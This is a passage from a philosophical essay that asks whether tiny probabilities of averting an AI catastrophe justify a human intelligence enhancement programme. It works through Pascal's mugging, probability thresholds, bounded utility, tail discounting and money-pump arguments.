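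So a couple's chance of tipping the balance depends on how many other families are likely to take part. It is greatest when the expected number of enhanced children is close to the minimum needed for success, and it can then be many times the equal share. If everyone expected about 100,000 children and success needed only 10,000, one more would add almost nothing. The same would be true if success needed a million, but then the whole programme would be nearly useless too. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post replying to Budolfson, similarly argues that the strongest reasons for an individual not to bother are usually also reasons for the group not to bother.

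The minimum may apply to people of a particular ability, such as the IQ of 205 that Benson-Tilsen aims for in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. At the earlier estimate of one such person per 50,000 enhanced children, a programme of 100,000 would produce two on average. The figures in the table apply if such people arise independently by chance.

| People at IQ 205 needed | Chance that 100,000 children include enough | Chance with 200,000 children | Effect of one extra child, compared with an equal share |
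|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% | about a third |
| 10 | 1 in 21,500 | 1 in 120 | about 8 times |

If one person is enough, the programme will probably produce her without the couple's child, so the equal share overstates the couple's contribution. If the world needs ten, the programme will almost certainly produce too few, but doubling its size would make success about 175 times as likely. In that case each extra child adds more than the average, although the average is tiny.

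If case 1 also required ten such people, the chance of averting a catastrophe would fall from 3 per cent to about one in 200,000, even if the ten always succeeded. The chance of backfire could stay at half a percentage point, because the other 99,998 children would be able enough to work for AI companies. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that harm may also have a threshold, because small groups of theorists who now work separately might start to combine their results once there were enough of them. If causing harm took fewer people than averting a catastrophe, a programme that stopped halfway could be worse than either a full one or none.

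## Judging whether the result is Pascalian

A choice is Pascalian when the case for it rests on a tiny probability of enormous value. Many people think that accepting such a case is a mistake, though they disagree about what the mistake is. In case 2, a couple who have one enhanced child lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 310 million, a figure that comes from multiplying guesses together. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected saving of about 26 lives. Few people ever do that much good, so the couple seem to have an excellent reason to have the child, even though they are almost certain to make no difference to whether the catastrophe happens.

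### A mugger without a gun

Yudkowsky named the problem of Pascal's mugging in a 2007 blog post. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines the mathematician Blaise Pascal in a dark alley with a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger can't threaten Pascal, so he offers a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds ten livres, the mugger will bring back ten times that amount tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in a thousand and refuses. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the amount, but Pascal refuses again because he thinks a stranger is much less likely to turn up with 20,000 livres than with 100.

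The mugger then says that he has magical powers. Before naming a reward, he asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion. The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 days, minus the one day his money is worth. Pascal finds no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet.

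Pascal was more careful in the first half of the conversation, when he lowered the probability as the promised sum grew. In the second half he agrees to a single probability for every possible promise, which lets the mugger choose the reward afterwards. To be safe, Pascal would have to lower the probability at least as fast as the reward rises, which is hard to justify. If he gives the mugger any chance at all and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be, some promise will always be large enough to persuade him. The mugger doesn't need an infinite reward, whereas the historical Pascal's wager recommends belief in God for the sake of an infinitely good afterlife.

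Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes a case where maximising expected value almost certainly doesn't work out best in the long run, contrary to a common defence of it. Every fifty years Satan offers to toss a coin. Heads will bring bliss on a vast number of planets, and tails will bring everyone on Earth fifty years of excruciating pain. He makes the offer 20 million times, but the chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex, a number with more digits than the universe has atoms. If the prize is large enough, someone who maximises expected value accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years without winning the prize.

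The case for enhancement could be a Pascal's mugging even though it involves no magic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) describes a stranger in a pub who asks for a free pint, using only plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic beliefs about how everyday actions might, with minute probability, affect it. An advocate of enhancement could make the same kind of argument without meaning to.

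### Whether the number is too small

Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) that sensible people routinely act on chances of about one in a million. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off, and nobody thinks they are falling for Pascal's mugging. In an election with *n* voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1/*n* and 10/*n*, depending on how close the race is, yet many people vote in elections with millions of voters. Astronomers look for asteroids on a collision course with Earth, although the chance of a "planet killer" arriving in a given century is only about one in a million to one in 10 million.

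Lewis therefore suggests that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the chance is one in a million or higher. He means this as a cautious limit. A smaller chance might also be worth acting on, though he thinks one in 10 billion is "reasonably pascalian".

His examples use different kinds of probability. The voter's figure is the chance that one act changes the result, so it is comparable with Δ, but the asteroid figure is the chance of the disaster itself. Commenters on his post raised this point about existential risk in general, and Thornley's coin illustrates it. The two probabilities can differ enormously. Kosonen estimates that giving $10,000 to asteroid detection lowers the risk of extinction this century by one in 33,000 trillion. Public approval of asteroid tracking therefore shows that people accept long odds for the field as a whole, but it is little evidence of whether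 they would accept the odds on that donation.

Another commenter noted that everyday precautions are repeated many times. Wearing a seat belt on one journey hardly matters, but the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 per cent, and wearing a belt on every journey cuts it noticeably. A couple has only a few children, and human extinction can happen only once, so the couple's tiny chance does not add up over many repetitions.

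By Lewis's standard, the programme's chance of averting a catastrophe is large enough in all three cases, since even in case 3 it is one in 200,000. The funder's chance is above the limit in case 1, at one in 40,000, but below it in case 2, at one in 3.1 million. The inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so case 2 is borderline for the funder. In case 3 the funder's chance is one in 200 million, far below the limit. The couple's chance is below the limit in every case, though only by a factor of four in case 1, and is one in 20 billion in case 3. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay defending concern about AI, warns that people who reason about chances near one in a billion will confuse themselves more than they learn.

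Whether a chance is Pascalian also depends on how much a person gives up for it. One of Lewis's commenters said Pascal's original wager would still feel Pascalian to him at a probability of 1 per cent, because it requires a large part of a person's life and belief in something that seems false. A couple who already want a child, and would use IVF anyway, give up much less for their one-in-4-million chance than a scientist who spends her whole career on enhancement.

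### Whether anything supports the number

The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on Lewis's post, argued that even a far smaller chance can be worth acting on if good evidence supports it. As an election grows, he reasoned, the chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks, but the number of people who benefit grows in proportion, so voting remains equally worthwhile. If sound astronomical models showed that a new tracking programme had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, he would take the calculation at face value. He considers a chance Pascalian only if it is both ridiculously small and "more or less made up", so that it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

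Chappell drew on an argument by Holden Karnofsky in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky objected to donors who multiply several rough guesses and give to whichever charity gets the highest result. A person in a $1,000 suit who sees a child drowning could guess wildly that $1,000 spent on medical research would save two lives, and conclude that she should let the child drown rather than ruin the suit.

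Karnofsky's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, does this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three real five-star reviews then scores about 4.0, and one with a hundred scores about 4.9. The score stays closer to the average when there are fewer real reviews.

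He applies the same idea to a mugging. Suppose that the value of a person's possible actions follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone tells her that a particular action is worth *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of *X*. Bayes's rule weights each figure by one over the square of its standard deviation, which gives

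(0 × 1 + *X* × 1/*X*²) / (1 + 1/*X*²) = *X*/(*X*² + 1).

Once the claimed value exceeds 1, promising more weakens the mugger's case. A claimed value of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1, and 100 becomes about 0.01.

This result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes a value of 100 practically impossible before anyone sees the evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Karnofsky that rough estimates do need adjusting towards prior expectations, but that a bell curve is the wrong starting point for a mugging. A curve that gives extreme values more probability would discount a large claim less. The same problem arises with enhancement, because a person can learn little from ordinary good deeds about how often someone gets a chance to help prevent extinction.

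The evidence for the links in the enhancement chain is very uneven, and it is weakest on whether enhanced people would avert a catastrophe or cause one. One of Lewis's commenters described a similar estimate that required multiplying five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five errors were in the same direction, the uncertainty in the product could reach a factor of 100,000. If they were independent, some would cancel, and the typical uncertainty would be a factor of about 170, which is still large.

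More discussion doesn't seem to settle the chance of catastrophe either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hardly moved either the subject experts or the superforecasters. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes a follow-up project with 22 people, some very worried about AI and some not. At the start, the worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent and the sceptics at 0.1 per cent. After perhaps 50 to 100 hours of work each, the two groups had moved very little towards each other. They expected that even the most informative single question they could find, once answered by 2030, would close the gap by only about one percentage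 point.

Their disagreement was largely about timing. Over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance to a broader group of AI disasters, including extinction, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. P(C) has no deadline, which complicates using the sceptics' 0.1 per cent for it. Such a sceptic may expect a substantial risk that comes late enough for enhanced people to help. But if enhancement would be common by then anyway, a programme that starts now would add little.

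Karger also says that nobody yet knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent with one form of the question and one in 15 million with another. The difference may have come from asking for odds instead of percentages, or from the example probabilities shown. A member of the organisers' staff, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said the size of the effect had surprised them. The staff member added that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's forecasters, because they had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities.

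Another warning sign is an estimate that keeps falling as people examine it. Another of Lewis's commenters imagined a debater who claims that a disaster has a 1 per cent chance. A minute of objections brings this down to 0.1 per cent, and another minute to 0.01 per cent, with five more objections still to come. The debater shouldn't settle on 0.01 per cent when she can predict that the estimate will keep falling. The longer GiveWell's staff examined an estimate of a charity's effect, the more unjustified optimism they found. Benson-Tilsen's estimate of one percentage point also shrank once the calculation included the conditions he had left out. However, a determined critic can always invent another objection or another stage, so a falling estimate is a warning only if the objections come from someone who would also have noticed reasons to raise it.

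None of the three cases is well supported as a whole. This matters least for the programme in case 1, where the estimate of Δ could be 25,000 times too high and the true value would still be one in a million. For case 2, the corresponding factor is about 320. The lack of support matters most for the couple, whose position is weaker than a voter's. The voter's chance comes from a well-understood model of elections, but the couple's comes from dividing a guess by 100,000, so it is no more reliable than the guess.

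The programme does have one advantage over the mugger's offer. A funder can pay for work on lab-grown eggs, see whether they mature, and then decide whether to pay for more, whereas Pascal can't check anything until he has handed over his wallet.

### Whether the argument works in reverse

Another commenter on Lewis's post tests for a mugging by asking whether the same reasoning would equally support the opposite act. Pascal has no more reason to believe in the mugger than in an unseen "anti-mugger" who will reward him for refusing. The two possibilities cancel, so he can keep his wallet. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes a related flaw in the original wager, which is that many religions promise eternal bliss to their own believers.

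The commenter's more elaborate example shows that even a very likely disaster can fail this test. A prophet who has made 100 correct predictions announces that her country will probably explode. The people can save it if every able-bodied adult stamps the correct foot while saying "Abracadabra", but stamping the wrong foot will destroy the country at once, and nobody knows which foot is correct. A politician who campaigns for the left foot is as likely to kill everyone as to save them. It would still make sense to ask the prophet which foot to stamp.

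For enhancement, the opposite act is to prevent the programme because it could backfire. The test therefore depends on how much more likely the programme is to avert a catastrophe than to cause one.

| | Chance of averting a catastrophe | Chance of causing one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | 1 in 33 | 1 in 200 | 6 to 1 |
| **Case 2** | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 2.8 to 1 |
| **Case 3** | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 2 |

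Case 1 passes because only a large error about backfire would reverse the conclusion. Case 2 is doubtful because a threefold error in a probability that nobody can measure would turn benefit into harm. In case 3 the arithmetic favours preventing the programme, but it relies on the same guesses. Halving the chance of backfire would bring Δ back to zero, so case 3 gives no good reason to support or prevent the programme.

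The ratio of benefit to harm is the same for a government, a funder and a couple, because dividing the programme into shares divides both equally. It would differ only if the number of enhanced people needed to avert catastrophe differed from the number needed for the programme to backfire. A funder who can't tell whether the benefit outweighs the harm can still pay for research on the question, such as a study of what leads very able young people to work on AI capabilities or on safety.

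### The grouping problem

The three factors behind the benefit in case 2 multiply to one in 2,000, and the couple's share of that is one in 200 million. The case should be judged by the product, because nobody benefits unless all the conditions hold. None of the factors looks Pascalian alone, since the smallest is one in twenty, so an advocate can make the case sound reasonable by defending them one at a time.

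But the product also depends on how much of the activity counts as one act. Lewis estimates that crossing a British road once without looking has about an 8 in a million chance of causing an injury that looking would have prevented. At one crossing a day for 80 years, that becomes about one in five. Someone who ignored every chance below one in 100,000 would therefore never look, even though she would regard the lifetime risk as serious. In response, Lewis relaxes his limit so that a chance is acceptable if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the activity.

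This is a problem only for people who ignore small chances. Someone who maximises expected value gets the same answer however she divides the programme, because 100,000 equal shares add up to the whole. If governments, funders and couples all ignored chances below one in a million, governments could approve the programme in case 2, but nobody would pay for it or take part in it.

Kosonen examines this difficulty in her No Difference Argument. In her example, a donor named Shivani could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 10 billion by giving $10,000 to AI safety. Either the catastrophe happens whatever she does, it doesn't happen whatever she does, or her gift prevents it. If she ignores the last possibility because it is so unlikely, her gift makes no difference in the remaining cases, so she should instead use the money to save two or three people from malaria. In the interview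 *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this the strongest of the three arguments she considers for why people who ignore small chances should not prioritize the far future.

She answers it with the example of an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth. Suppose ten million defence systems could fire at it, each at a small cost and with an independent one in a million chance of stopping it. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99 per cent. But if each operator ignores a chance that small, no one fires and the asteroid hits.

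Kosonen says that to avoid this result, people would have to consider whether they and others *together* have a real chance of making a difference. She thinks they do in AI safety. She assumes that the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1 per cent and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it, lowering the risk by one in 100,000. She regards this as conservative, because a survey of experts had given a median risk of 5 per cent. She concludes that the No Difference Argument fails either way. If people should consider the group's chance, it is large enough to matter, and if they shouldn't, ignoring small chances is a bad rule because it leads to disasters like the asteroid.

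Her assumption also lets us compare enhancement with AI safety. The programme removes a twentieth of the risk in case 1 and about a three-hundredth in case 2. If it costs $11 billion, including the births, that is about 0.45 per cent of the risk per billion dollars in case 1 and 0.03 per cent in case 2, compared with Kosonen's 1 per cent for AI safety. If parents pay for the births and the programme costs only $1 billion, enhancement removes five times as much risk per dollar as AI safety in case 1 and about a third as much in case 2. Kosonen's 1 per cent is a rough assumption, which she takes from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. So a programme can be far from a mugging and still be a poor use of money.

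Grouping doesn't always turn a tiny chance into a respectable one. Kosonen notes that if a vast number of people all paid Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them received the happy days would still be tiny, because every payment depends on whether he has magical powers. Enhancement lies between the mugger and the asteroid. All 100,000 couples depend on the same technique, the same date for powerful AI and the same political conditions, so adding couples can't raise the chance of success above the chance that those conditions are favourable. The programme's Δ already accounts for this shared uncertainty, so grouping still gives a respectable number in cases 1 and 2.

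Kosonen repeated the argument in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023). A commenter on a summary of that paper objected that a person controls only her own act, so she can't choose the outcome in which everyone else also cooperates. The commenter sees no reason why someone who judges acts by their consequences for people's welfare should count the group's chance. On this view, a person has no reason to abandon a rule just because everyone would do badly by following it, since she doesn't choose what rule the others follow.

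One of several replies Kosonen discusses draws on the philosopher Julia Nefsky, who argues that a person can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it, as long as the result is still undecided and depends on whether enough people contribute. A voter whose candidate wins by thousands of votes has helped in this sense. But this gives a couple a reason to take part only if they care about contributing, not only about what their act changes.

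Another reply comes from evidential decision theory, on which people should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. If a couple's decision is good evidence about what similar couples will decide, they can count the effects of those couples' decisions too. In case 1, four couples together would have a one in a million chance of averting a catastrophe, and in case 2 about 310 couples would be needed for the same chance. The commenter finds this theory plausible but doubts that enough people's choices are linked to one's own, unless those people include some in a vast number of other universes. Couples also have many reasons of their own for choosing whether to have an enhanced child, so one couple's choice may be only weak evidence about another's.

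The objection has no force against a government that can decide whether the programme happens, because its decision then makes the whole difference Δ. It has some force against a large funder, unless her gift persuades others to give or completes a budget. It is strongest against the couple. They can't avoid it by imagining that they choose for 100,000 families, and Benson-Tilsen's firewall prevents anyone from making that choice for them.

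### Which cases pass, and for whom

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large enough for a government** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Large enough for the funder** | Yes | Borderline | No |
| **Large enough for the couple** | Just short | No | No |
| **Well supported by evidence** | No, but with a wide margin for error | No | No |
| **Clearly better than the opposite act** | Yes | Doubtful | No |

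For a government in case 1, the programme is an ordinary long shot, so calling it a mugging doesn't answer the argument. A critic has to show that the inputs are too high or that the money would do more good elsewhere. In case 2, a government's main reason to hesitate is the risk of backfire, because a chance of one in 3,100 is not too small to act on. For the couple, the danger from AI is a poor reason to have an enhanced child in any of the cases, so they should base the decision on what is good for them and for the child.

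The funder's position is harder to judge because she doesn't know which case is true. With the earlier weights of 10, 60 and 30 per cent, the programme's average Δ is about one in 370. Her share is about one in 370,000, which is large enough by Lewis's standard. The programme is about five times as likely to avert a catastrophe as to cause one. But these results depend almost entirely on the 10 per cent weight on case 1, which is a guess. If she lowered it to 1 per cent and moved the other 9 percentage points to case 3, her share would fall to about one in 2.3 million.

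## Applying rules that cap value or ignore small probabilities

Two kinds of rule would stop the funder in case 2 from letting an enormous stake make up for a tiny chance. Bounded utility puts a fixed cap on the value of any outcome. Probability discounting treats probabilities below some threshold as zero.

Capping value and ignoring small probabilities are both old answers to the St Petersburg game, a puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. In the modern version, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ units of value if that takes *n* tosses. The chance of needing exactly *n* tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of game adds 1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore give up any finite sum to play, even though she will win only two units half the time.

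### A ceiling of eight billion lives

Suppose the funder caps the value of any outcome at the survival of the eight billion people now alive. If we assume that every AI catastrophe would kill all of them, the programme's Δ of one in 3,100 is worth about 2.6 million lives in expectation, and her thousandth of the programme is worth about 2,600.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post about whether the far future should dominate people's choices, uses an estimate of 10²⁴ future beings. On that estimate, the funder's share would be worth about 3 × 10¹⁷ lives without the cap. The cap reduces this to 2,600 lives, which is still a great deal of good for one gift, so the case for the programme does not depend on a vast future.

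Whether the programme is good value depends on how much the funder pays. The same post assumes that about $4,000 spent on something like bed nets saves a life. If parents pay for the births, the funder's share costs $1 million, which would save 250 people from malaria, about a tenth as many as the programme saves in expectation. If she also pays for her share of the births, she spends $11 million, which would save 2,750 people from malaria. The two options are then about equal, but the malaria estimate is much better supported.

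The programme's value falls in proportion to the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 million lives, the funder's share is worth 32 lives. The malaria gift keeps its full value because the few hundred lives it saves are far below the ceiling. Malaria becomes the better choice for the $1 million gift once the ceiling falls below about 780 million lives.

The result also depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling. Suppose that value levels off gradually, with every ten billion good lives adding half as much as the ten billion before. If 100 billion good lives exist in distant galaxies, saving humanity and saving people from malaria are both worth 1,024 times less than they would be in an otherwise empty universe. The funder then has no reason to switch charities, but much less reason to give her money away at all.

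Beckstead and Thomas (2023) object in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that, if value is capped, enough good things in remote galaxies long ago could make it trivial to help hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty, which seems wrong to them. They also describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was as good as the records show, the world is already near the cap and further improvements barely count. So even though a cap stops tiny chances of enormous value from dominating, it might still be better for the utopia's citizens to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy is real than to help everyone alive.

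The funder could avoid the problem by applying her ceiling only to people alive now, whatever has happened elsewhere. But she would then have to refuse to trade any of their safety for a better future. She would not raise the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion even to turn a future of eight billion good lives into one of eight trillion, because the extra lives are above her ceiling.

### Why some theorists want a ceiling anyway

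The most common argument for capping utility comes from the axioms behind expected utility theory. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an encyclopedia entry on the game, explains that the standard sets of axioms all imply bounded utility. The important axiom is continuity, which says that if a person prefers C to B and B to A, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. If C had infinite value, even the slightest chance of it would beat B, so no such gamble would exist. Unbounded utility breaks the axiom because it allows a St Petersburg game, which has infinite expected value even though every prize is finite.

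Someone who finds the game coherent can reply that it is a reason to give up continuity. A cap on value also conflicts with the common belief that saving twice as many people is twice as good. Kosonen proves that a person who adds up everyone's welfare and then caps the total will sometimes choose a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some.

Capping total value can lead someone choosing for a group to pick the option that gives each member less in expectation. For example, ten people can each have one extra year of life for certain, or they can share one coin toss that gives each of them three years on heads and nothing on tails. The toss gives each person 1.5 years in expectation. But if the total cannot count for more than ten years, the 30 years they would get on heads count as ten, so the toss is worth five and the certain option is worth ten.

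This objection is weaker for the programme in case 2, because the cap matches the number of people who could die, so it doesn't imply that the last billion deaths would matter less than the first. But the cap excludes future people, and someone who thinks their lives matter needs another reason to leave them out.

### Thresholds from Buffon to Monton

Bernoulli himself preferred to ignore small chances. According to Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, he suggested treating probabilities of one in 64 or less as zero, which made his original game worth two and a half ducats. Jean d'Alembert proposed a threshold of one in 128. Bernoulli's cousin Daniel, better known for his work on diminishing utility, wanted a more cautious threshold of one in 100,000.

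The naturalist Buffon concluded that people may ignore any chance of about one in 10,000 or less, because mortality tables gave a healthy man of 56 about that chance of dying in the next 24 hours, and such a man doesn't worry about it. *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that people may be wrong to ignore a risk even if they do ignore it. The man may also ignore this one only because he can't do much about it. He would probably take a free pill that removed the day's risk.

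In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen attributes the threshold of one in 144,768 to Condorcet, who justified it in a similar way. Neugebauer, however, reports that Condorcet objected to treating small probabilities as zero. The modern version comes from *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019), which argues that in some situations, people who maximise expected utility will needlessly face a high probability of ending up poor and close to death. Monton sets his threshold at one in 2 quadrillion but thinks reasonable people can choose different ones.

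The simplest way to apply a threshold is naive discounting, which drops every outcome less likely than the threshold and scales up the other probabilities until they add to one. The table applies this method to the chance of averting a catastrophe in case 2.

| Threshold | Programme: 1 in 2,000 | Funder: 1 in 2 million | Couple: 1 in 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buffon:** 1 in 10,000 | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
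| **Condorcet:** 1 in 144,768 | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| **Monton:** 1 in 2 quadrillion | Counts | Counts | Counts |

Under the two older thresholds, a government should consider the programme but the funder should not. Even the couple's chance is ten million times higher than Monton's threshold. That threshold does exclude the offer from Bostrom's mugger, whom Pascal gave one chance in 10 quadrillion of delivering. A threshold this low can therefore rule out claims like the mugger's without dismissing the case for enhancement, but it doesn't help with the harder question of whether one in 2 million is too small.

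A threshold can also remove the harm and keep the benefit, or the reverse. A larger funder who pays for 2 per cent of the programme has a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and about a one in 280,000 chance of causing one. By Condorcet's threshold she should count the benefit and ignore the harm, so the gift looks safer than it is. For the whole programme in case 3, the threshold removes the one in 200,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and keeps the one in 100,000 chance of backfire. Anyone who discounts small probabilities should therefore check the sign of Δ before removing any of them.

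People who ignore probabilities below a threshold also become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one when both fall below it, as Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory*. A funder who follows Buffon would value two gifts of the same size equally, even if one had a one in 2 million chance of averting a catastrophe and the other one in 2 billion.

### How finely to divide the outcomes

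Naive discounting gives different answers depending on how someone describes the possibilities. *The St. Petersburg Paradox* uses the example of a shuffled pack of cards. Each possible order has a chance of about one in 8 × 10⁶⁷, far below any threshold, but one of them is certain to occur.

The danger from AI can be divided up in the same way. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe spread evenly over 50 years is a chance of about one in 183,000 on any given day. If "catastrophe on 4 January 2055" counts as a separate outcome, Buffon and Condorcet would ignore it, and would ignore catastrophe on every other day too, so they would ignore the whole risk. Kosonen says that ignoring a high overall risk for this reason would be mad, but that it is hard to see how naive discounting avoids it.

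The philosopher Nicholas Smith replies that the threshold can vary between decisions, so nobody has to ignore half a million one-in-a-million events together. He claims only that a rational person *may* ignore chances below the threshold. This is easier to defend than saying they must, but it would leave the funder free to give or not.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests merging neighbouring outcomes until each group is likely enough to count, but it is hard to decide which outcomes to merge. Suppose we ignore chances below one in a million, and a gamble offers a prize of ten million units and a prize of one unit, each with a chance of one in 1.5 million. Neither prize counts separately. Merging them gives an average prize of about five million units with a chance of about 1.3 in a million, so the large prize now counts only because it was grouped with a trivial one.

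The post therefore allows merging only between prizes of similar size. This works for catastrophes on different days, which are all about equally bad, but not for a gamble with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last. None of those prizes can be merged, so the rule discards them all. The author concedes this failure but doubts that any other theory handles the gamble sensibly. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that any procedure for deciding which small-probability outcomes to keep will either readmit extreme long shots or produce circular preferences.

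### Dropping only the best and the worst

Tail discounting avoids the problem of description by ranking outcomes by value. Someone using a threshold of one in 10,000 ranks all the possible futures from worst to best, then sets aside the worst and best 0.01 per cent by probability. She compares her options by the expected value of what remains, and considers the discarded outcomes only to break a tie. She can treat a catastrophe as one outcome or as 18,000 outcomes, one for each day it might happen, and get the same result, because all the catastrophes rank together at the bottom.

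In case 2, catastrophes fill the lowest 10 per cent of the line without the programme and the lowest 9.968 per cent with it. Setting aside the worst 0.01 per cent leaves 9.99 percentage points of catastrophe without the programme and 9.958 with it. The difference is 0.032 percentage points, which is the programme's full Δ.

The funder's gift also counts under tail discounting. It moves the boundary between catastrophe and safety by only one part in 3.1 million, but that boundary is a tenth of the way along the line, far from either end. Someone who uses tail discounting compares the probability of catastrophe with and without the gift, rather than considering the probability that the gift will prevent one. Buffon's threshold therefore rules out the gift if the funder applies the threshold to her chance of making a difference, but not if she applies it to the tails.

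Tail discounting can remove extreme futures. If space settlement and digital minds are unlikely enough, they fall within the best 0.01 per cent of outcomes and are ignored. Kosonen thinks the expected future would probably still contain enough people to matter greatly. With the cap of eight billion, the funder's case doesn't depend on the extreme futures.

Beckstead and Thomas set out this version carefully because the naive one is so flawed, but they still reject it. Near the threshold, it can make a microscopic difference in probability more important than any difference in value. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that falls just below the threshold would be no better than a chance of creating one good life that falls just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, any certain good is still worse than a 0.000011 chance of something sufficiently enormous, a bet hardly less objectionable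 than those the rule excludes.

### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which a person willingly accepts, that together guarantee a loss. Gustafsson (2022) gives the usual example in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A person prefers C to A, B to C and A to B. She starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then trades B and a small sum of money for A, which leaves her with what she started with but less money.

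*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) shows that people who discount probabilities can lose money in a less obvious way. They violate an axiom called independence, which requires that if X is better than Y, then a given chance of X is better than the same chance of Y. Suppose a woman ignores chances below one in 10,000 and prefers a one in 5,000 chance of saving a billion people to the certainty of saving one.

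Suppose she owns a ticket that gives her the one in 5,000 chance of saving a billion people only if two coins both land heads. Her overall chance is one in 20,000, which she ignores. For a dollar, a dealer offers to swap it for a ticket that will certainly save one person if both coins land heads. She accepts, because she prefers a one in four chance of saving one person to a chance she treats as zero. If both coins land heads, her new ticket is certain to save one person, but she would rather have the one in 5,000 chance of saving a billion, so she pays another dollar to swap back. She has then paid two dollars for the ticket she started with. Otherwise, both tickets are worthless and she has lost one dollar.

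Something similar could happen to a funder without any dealer. In case 2, someone who pays for 1 per cent of the programme has a one in 200,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. Under Condorcet's threshold, she should ignore that chance and give nothing. Suppose the genetic technique has a 30 per cent chance of working. If it does work, the same share has a one in 60,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which she should count. She would therefore refuse to fund the research and, if it succeeded, wish she had funded it, although she knew beforehand that success would change her mind.

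The funder could avoid this by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it, even when she would later prefer to change. Gustafsson argues against this kind of resolve. If she decides now what to do in every case, she has to explain why better information she gets later shouldn't count. Kosonen's thesis calls the independence money pump a difficult challenge for people who discount. It is less of a practical danger than it sounds, because nobody is likely to offer her such trades repeatedly. But it shows that her judgement of a research programme would depend on whether she assesses it all at once or stage by stage.

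### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas prove that the difficulties go beyond particular versions of these rules. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that has a 99.9 per cent chance of giving ten years, which seems an excellent trade. Each further trade also multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

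There are only three ways to respond:

- A **reckless** person accepts every trade, giving up a certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous.
- A **timid** person refuses some trade, even though the prize could grow by any amount and its probability falls only slightly.
- Someone with **intransitive** preferences thinks each ticket better than the one before, but denies that the last is better than the first.

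Bounded utility and probability discounting are both timid, meaning that someone who follows either rule will at some point refuse a slightly smaller chance at a larger prize, however large. Under bounded utility, she stops trading when more years add almost nothing. Under discounting with a threshold, she stops when the next trade would take the chance below it. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to soften the threshold by having the weight of a probability shrink smoothly to zero, and by adding up small losses of probability before counting them. She still reaches a point where she refuses to trade, which the paper presents as an advantage of discounting.

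Beckstead and Thomas have a further argument against timidity. It begins with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. The first change makes the rescue save 10,000 instead, but with a 1 per cent failure rate, in which case it saves 999. This is clearly an improvement. Each later change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the number saved on failure by one. After a thousand changes, the rescue saves nobody if it fails, but there is a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people. If every change is an improvement, the last rescue must be better than the first, but a timid person may have to deny this.

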